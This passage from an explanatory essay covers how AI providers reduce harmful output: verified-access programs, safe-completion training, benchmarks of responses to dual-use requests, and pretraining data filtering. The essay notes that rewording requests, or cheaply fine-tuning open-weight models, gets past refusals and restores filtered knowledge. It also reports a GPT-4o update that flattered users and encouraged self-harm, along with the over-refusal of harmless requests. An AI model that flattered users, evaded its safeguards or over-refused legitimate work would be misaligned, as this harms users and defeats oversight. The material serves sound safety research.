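None of these accounts gives the number of people who edited their requests, switched models or applied for verification. Anthropic could work out much of this from its logs by comparing users who met a false alarm in their first week with similar users who met none. It would have to interpret rewording carefully, because the logs would look the same whether a nurse clarified a request by adding that it concerned a patient's prescription or someone else invented that patient to get an answer.

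### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic lets people in the professions that its classifiers block most apply for different safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program serves people who do defensive security work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program serves biologists and drug developers. Members can use models such as Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions in their own field, while the other safeguards stay in place.

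Facebook sent doubtful security alarms to specialists, whereas Anthropic keeps its public filter unchanged and gives specialists a more permissive one. Harmful requests should be rarer among people whose identity and employer the company has checked, so an even smaller share of the public filter's alarms would be correct for them than for the public. Verification also makes it easier to keep the public filter broad, because the people with the strongest reason to complain about it have an alternative.

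The programs are a much safer kind of exemption than the allow-rules in Claude Code, because someone other than the user grants the exemption and it covers a known field of work. Like an old suppression comment, the exemption could still remain after the reason for it is gone, for example if a member changes jobs, so verification would need regular renewal.

When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and the life sciences program had just enrolled its first participants. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access so that security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers may find it harder to show that they qualify, even if they ask the same questions as professionals.

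People outside these programs still encountered false alarms, though less often. A month after reporting 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, Anthropic wrote in the October announcement that the safeguards on its generally available models, including Fable 5.1, still "block most cyber work".

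## Training instead of filtering: safe completions and filtered training data

A provider can also train the model so that it produces less output that needs blocking. Google's tool teams did something similar when they fixed every instance of a fault before making the check for it a compiler error.

Two ways to make a model safer through training instead of filtering its outputs have been studied closely. OpenAI changes how its models answer by training them to give the most helpful answer its safety rules allow, which it calls a safe completion. Other developers limit what a model knows by removing hazardous documents from its training data.

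### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models to answer a request in full if they judged it acceptable and to refuse it otherwise. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this works badly for dual-use requests, because the model has to guess the user's intentions from the wording.

Their alternative has two stages. First, the model learns from example answers written by a model that had consulted OpenAI's safety policy. Each example takes one of three forms:

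- a full answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without practical detail, if the topic is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests alternatives

In the second stage, the model answers many requests and AI graders score each answer. The safety score *s* runs from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score *h* also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The model's reward is:

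*r* = *h* × *s*

Multiplying the scores means that an answer must be both safe and helpful to earn much. These invented scores show how four answers to one dual-use request might compare:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Refusal of the risky part, with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

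OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illegal activity. The old version required the model to refuse any request that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. The new version instead prohibits answers that would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but may not give instructions. It should still refuse to give even general information to someone who states a harmful aim.

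### One request under both methods

Yuan and colleagues compare the methods on a question about how to set off a small firework charge electrically from a distance. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, points out that the person asking might be preparing a July 4th display, doing a school project or building explosives.

OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, gave a full answer with figures and a list of parts. When the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly, in a prompt that began "Tell me how to light", o3 refused in one sentence.

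GPT-5, which was trained with safe completions, received the first version. It declined to give the figures and explained why. It referred the user to fire safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheets and certified firing systems, and offered to set up the calculation with blanks for the manufacturer's values.

An honest display operator would have found o3's full answer more useful. In the cost comparison used for Claude Fable 5, a safe completion lowers *C*, the cost of a false alarm, much as falling back to another model does, but it still withholds information from some honest users.

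### How the two methods compared

Yuan and colleagues tested both methods on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users on sensitive topics. They first compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and then compared o3 with GPT-5. An AI grader judged the answers:

| Effect of safe-completion training | Harmless requests | Dual-use requests | Harmful requests |
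|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, matched models | Similar | Higher | Similar |
| Helpfulness of safe answers, matched models | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | More than 1 point higher on a 4-point scale |
| Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 | Higher | 9 percentage points higher | 10 percentage points higher |

The comparison between the matched models is better evidence than the one between o3 and GPT-5, which also differ in size, training data and general ability. The largest gain in helpfulness between the matched models was on harmful requests, which is little evidence about false alarms. The helpfulness scale also favours the new method on such requests, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. Helpfulness improved only slightly on harmless requests, and Yuan and colleagues don't report separately how often either model refused them.

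When safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less dangerous. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the AI grader. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the matched model trained to refuse. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

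### Five ways of asking the same question

An independent test in July 2026 found that models still depend heavily on a request's wording. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of requests for *OpenSafeIntent* and gave them to 20 models from several companies. Each set contained a harmless, a dual-use and a harmful version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version.

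GPT-5.4 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, 0.56 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.42. But across all 20 models, only 53% of the dual-use requests got safe answers to all five wordings. Another 25% got a mix of safe and unsafe answers, and 21% got only unsafe ones.

The study also suggests that keeping an answer general isn't enough to make it safe. Answers that stayed on the risky topic but left out practical detail were unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct answers (52%). When a model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that, only 19% of its answers were unsafe. The models may have given general answers mainly to the riskiest requests, so these figures don't show that leaving out detail makes an answer less safe.

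GPT-5.4 often seemed able to identify the right policy but failed to follow it. When Uppaal and colleagues showed it requests that it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate, it often selected a limited answer or a refusal.

These percentages are rough because another AI model judged the answers. On dual-use requests, its harm scores differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while people's scores differed from one another's by 0.56. The averages also cover models with many kinds of safety training, so they aren't a test of OpenAI's method specifically.

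*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and constructive suggestions to refusals but doesn't change which requests the model refuses. This should make false alarms less annoying without reducing their number.

### Removing documents before training

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model would remain ignorant of hazardous biology if that collection didn't cover it. Their filter has two stages:

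1. A program searches each document for terms from a list that an AI model compiled from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which is about 92% of them.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges hazardous.

As in Code Shield, most of the material goes through only a first check that takes little computing, and the rest also gets a second check that takes more. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model did.

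O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the main training text.

The study measured hazardous knowledge with harmless questions about subjects close to bioweapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others. Filtering also lowered their scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but by less than the best methods applied after training did. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no noticeable loss.

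Anthropic got a smaller effect with a classifier like those it uses to filter chats. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used it to remove documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model's other abilities did not drop significantly at the classifier threshold they chose.

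Chen and colleagues compared six ways of spotting hazardous documents, and the one that scored highest in tests was not the best filter in practice. It was a large model that classified each document using written instructions, and it needed too much compute to run on the whole collection. When the team used it in a two-step filter with a classifier that needed less compute, the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. The team had tested the classifiers on AI-written documents, which may have differed too much from real web pages.

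### Why open-weight models need more than a filter

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware without any output filter that came with it. This is like suppressing every static analysis warning in a project, and the model's developer cannot reverse it.

Training a model to refuse is only a little more durable than filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of a study it worked on, argues that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only where the developer controls access. Safe completions probably have the same weakness, because developers also add them after pretraining.

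Mistakes in an open-weight release are also permanent. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because downloaded copies would have remained in use.

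Open-weight models are also capable enough for this to matter. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced ones tend to be only several months behind the best closed models. Information that a model never learned is harder to restore than a filter is to remove, so filtering the training data gives open-weight developers protection that is harder to undo than what the other methods provide.

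### How long the ignorance lasts

A user can add knowledge that developers left out of a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about hazardous biology. The models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly weakened the added safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. An honest user who fine-tunes a model for their own work may therefore remove such safeguards by accident.

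Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to restore the knowledge would still cost less than $100, if suitable text is available. Finding that text may be harder. The dataset O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, including the accompanying tests, and it covers only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information.

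Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the tenfold advantage of the filtered ones could disappear or even reverse.

Maiwald and colleagues found similar strengths and weaknesses when they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins. Filtering had more effect on larger models. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as usual at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, fine-tuning restored the missing ability for about $80 or less, even in the largest model.

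A newer method makes filtered knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals during pretraining, also used some of those documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the original training text, so the barrier is still small. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology.

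### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and the models trained on filtered data did well when given a passage containing each answer. An assistant that can search the web may find such passages on its own.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information can also read it without a model. This reply is good if the model only repeats the passage, but weaker if the model helps a beginner understand or apply it.

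Circuit breaking covers part of this gap by training a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. Models trained this way did badly on the 1,000 questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone, but none of the defences worked against someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the hazardous text.

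The same weakness could be useful when a model runs on its provider's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users' models access to a library of sensitive material while keeping it from everyone else. Professionals verified by Anthropic now get different safeguards. Under this arrangement, they could use the same model as the public, with extra documents.

### Over-refusal by trained models

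Moving a rule into training doesn't remove its false positives. A model can refuse a harmless request even without a filter, as o3 might have done with a fireworks operator who phrased the question bluntly.

Filtering the training data can make over-refusal worse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports an experiment that also used medicine as a substitute for a forbidden topic. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. A model trained on a collection without medical documents refused general questions almost as often as medical ones. A second model, trained on the same collection with only the medical words and phrases removed, refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase on general questions. How developers filter the data can therefore affect how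 well a model later distinguishes harmless requests from forbidden ones.

Safe completions make over-refusal harder to count. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that read images, separates full answers, refusals and safe completions, and leaves safe completions out of its over-refusal rate. This is reasonable if the partial answer gives the user what they needed. But a provider that counts only outright refusals could report fewer false positives just because its model now withholds part of an answer instead of all of it.

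### Slower corrections and fewer records

Anthropic could revise its classifiers within weeks, but a rule in the training data takes longer to correct. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may not notice a bad data filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Changing a safe-completion policy doesn't require new pretraining, but it does require another round of training and new tests of the model's other behavior.

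A trained rule is also harder to audit than an output filter, which can log every alarm for staff to sample. A model that never learned a subject raises no alarm, so its poor answers look like ordinary gaps in its knowledge. Users had the same difficulty with the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

Developers can measure the effect of filtering by training a second model on unfiltered text, as both O'Brien's and Chen's teams did, but this is very expensive for the largest models. They could at least publish what they removed. Casper and colleagues complain that the documents released with models often omit how much data the developers filtered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a language model whose developers filtered its training data and then gave it safety training. The report lists personal data and sexual content among the material removed, but its section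 on filtering gives neither the amount removed nor any measure of the effect.

It is hard to say when data filtering works. Casper and colleagues mention a study by Wallace and others in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, in contrast to the results of O'Brien and Chen. Without details of what each team removed, outsiders can't easily tell why the results differ.

### The harmless documents a filter removes

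Data filters also have false positives. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 9.4% of documents in the last part of training, which used more scientific text. With the classifier as a second stage, the filter removed only 5.0%. If the classifier was right, almost half of the flagged documents were harmless.

These mistakes don't interrupt anyone. A biology student can't see that a useful article is missing from the training data and has nothing to click past or reword. The model loses a little knowledge, which probably affects mainly people whose work is close to the forbidden subject. When the target was medicine, Rathi and Radford's models and Glarou and Jaggi's models also lost some knowledge of biology.

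In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) found that large models trained with enough computing power benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor quality. They studied filters for quality, not safety, but their result suggests that developers shouldn't assume a document removed by mistake was worthless.

Rathi and Radford's approach loses less good text than removing whole documents because it removes only single words and phrases. An article about farming may mention a disease in one sentence, and the model can still learn from the rest. The approach was also more thorough in their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters and predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing.

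A developer with a poor classifier can also lower its threshold to remove more data. Rathi and Radford found that this can still work well with enough pretraining, but it gives up precision for recall, as Anthropic did with its first biology filter for Fable 5.

Deleting documents from training data does less to prevent behavior that doesn't depend on particular facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be insulting or agree to a harmful request without any specialized knowledge, while hazardous biology requires precise facts found in relatively few documents. Filtering is also difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

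For such behavior, developers can change the training text instead of only deleting from it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrite unsafe text and include examples of refusals in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Timing may also matter. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models whose safety measures began at the start of pretraining were the safest after fine-tuning on mathematics.

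Any method that trains a model against a checker can also teach it to satisfy the checker without making it safer.

### Why a safer model makes its filter less precise

A provider can train the model and also keep an output filter, but better training will not by itself reduce the filter's false alarms. In the earlier example, the filter wrongly stopped 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and about 16% of its alarms were correct. If better training made harmful exchanges a tenth as common, the same filter would still stop just as many harmless ones, and only 1.9% of its alarms would be correct.

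Honest users would see no improvement until the provider narrowed the filter or raised its threshold. Better training gives the provider a reason to do so, because it lowers the chance of harm in the exchanges the filter flags, so some blocks no longer prevent enough harm to justify the burden on honest users.
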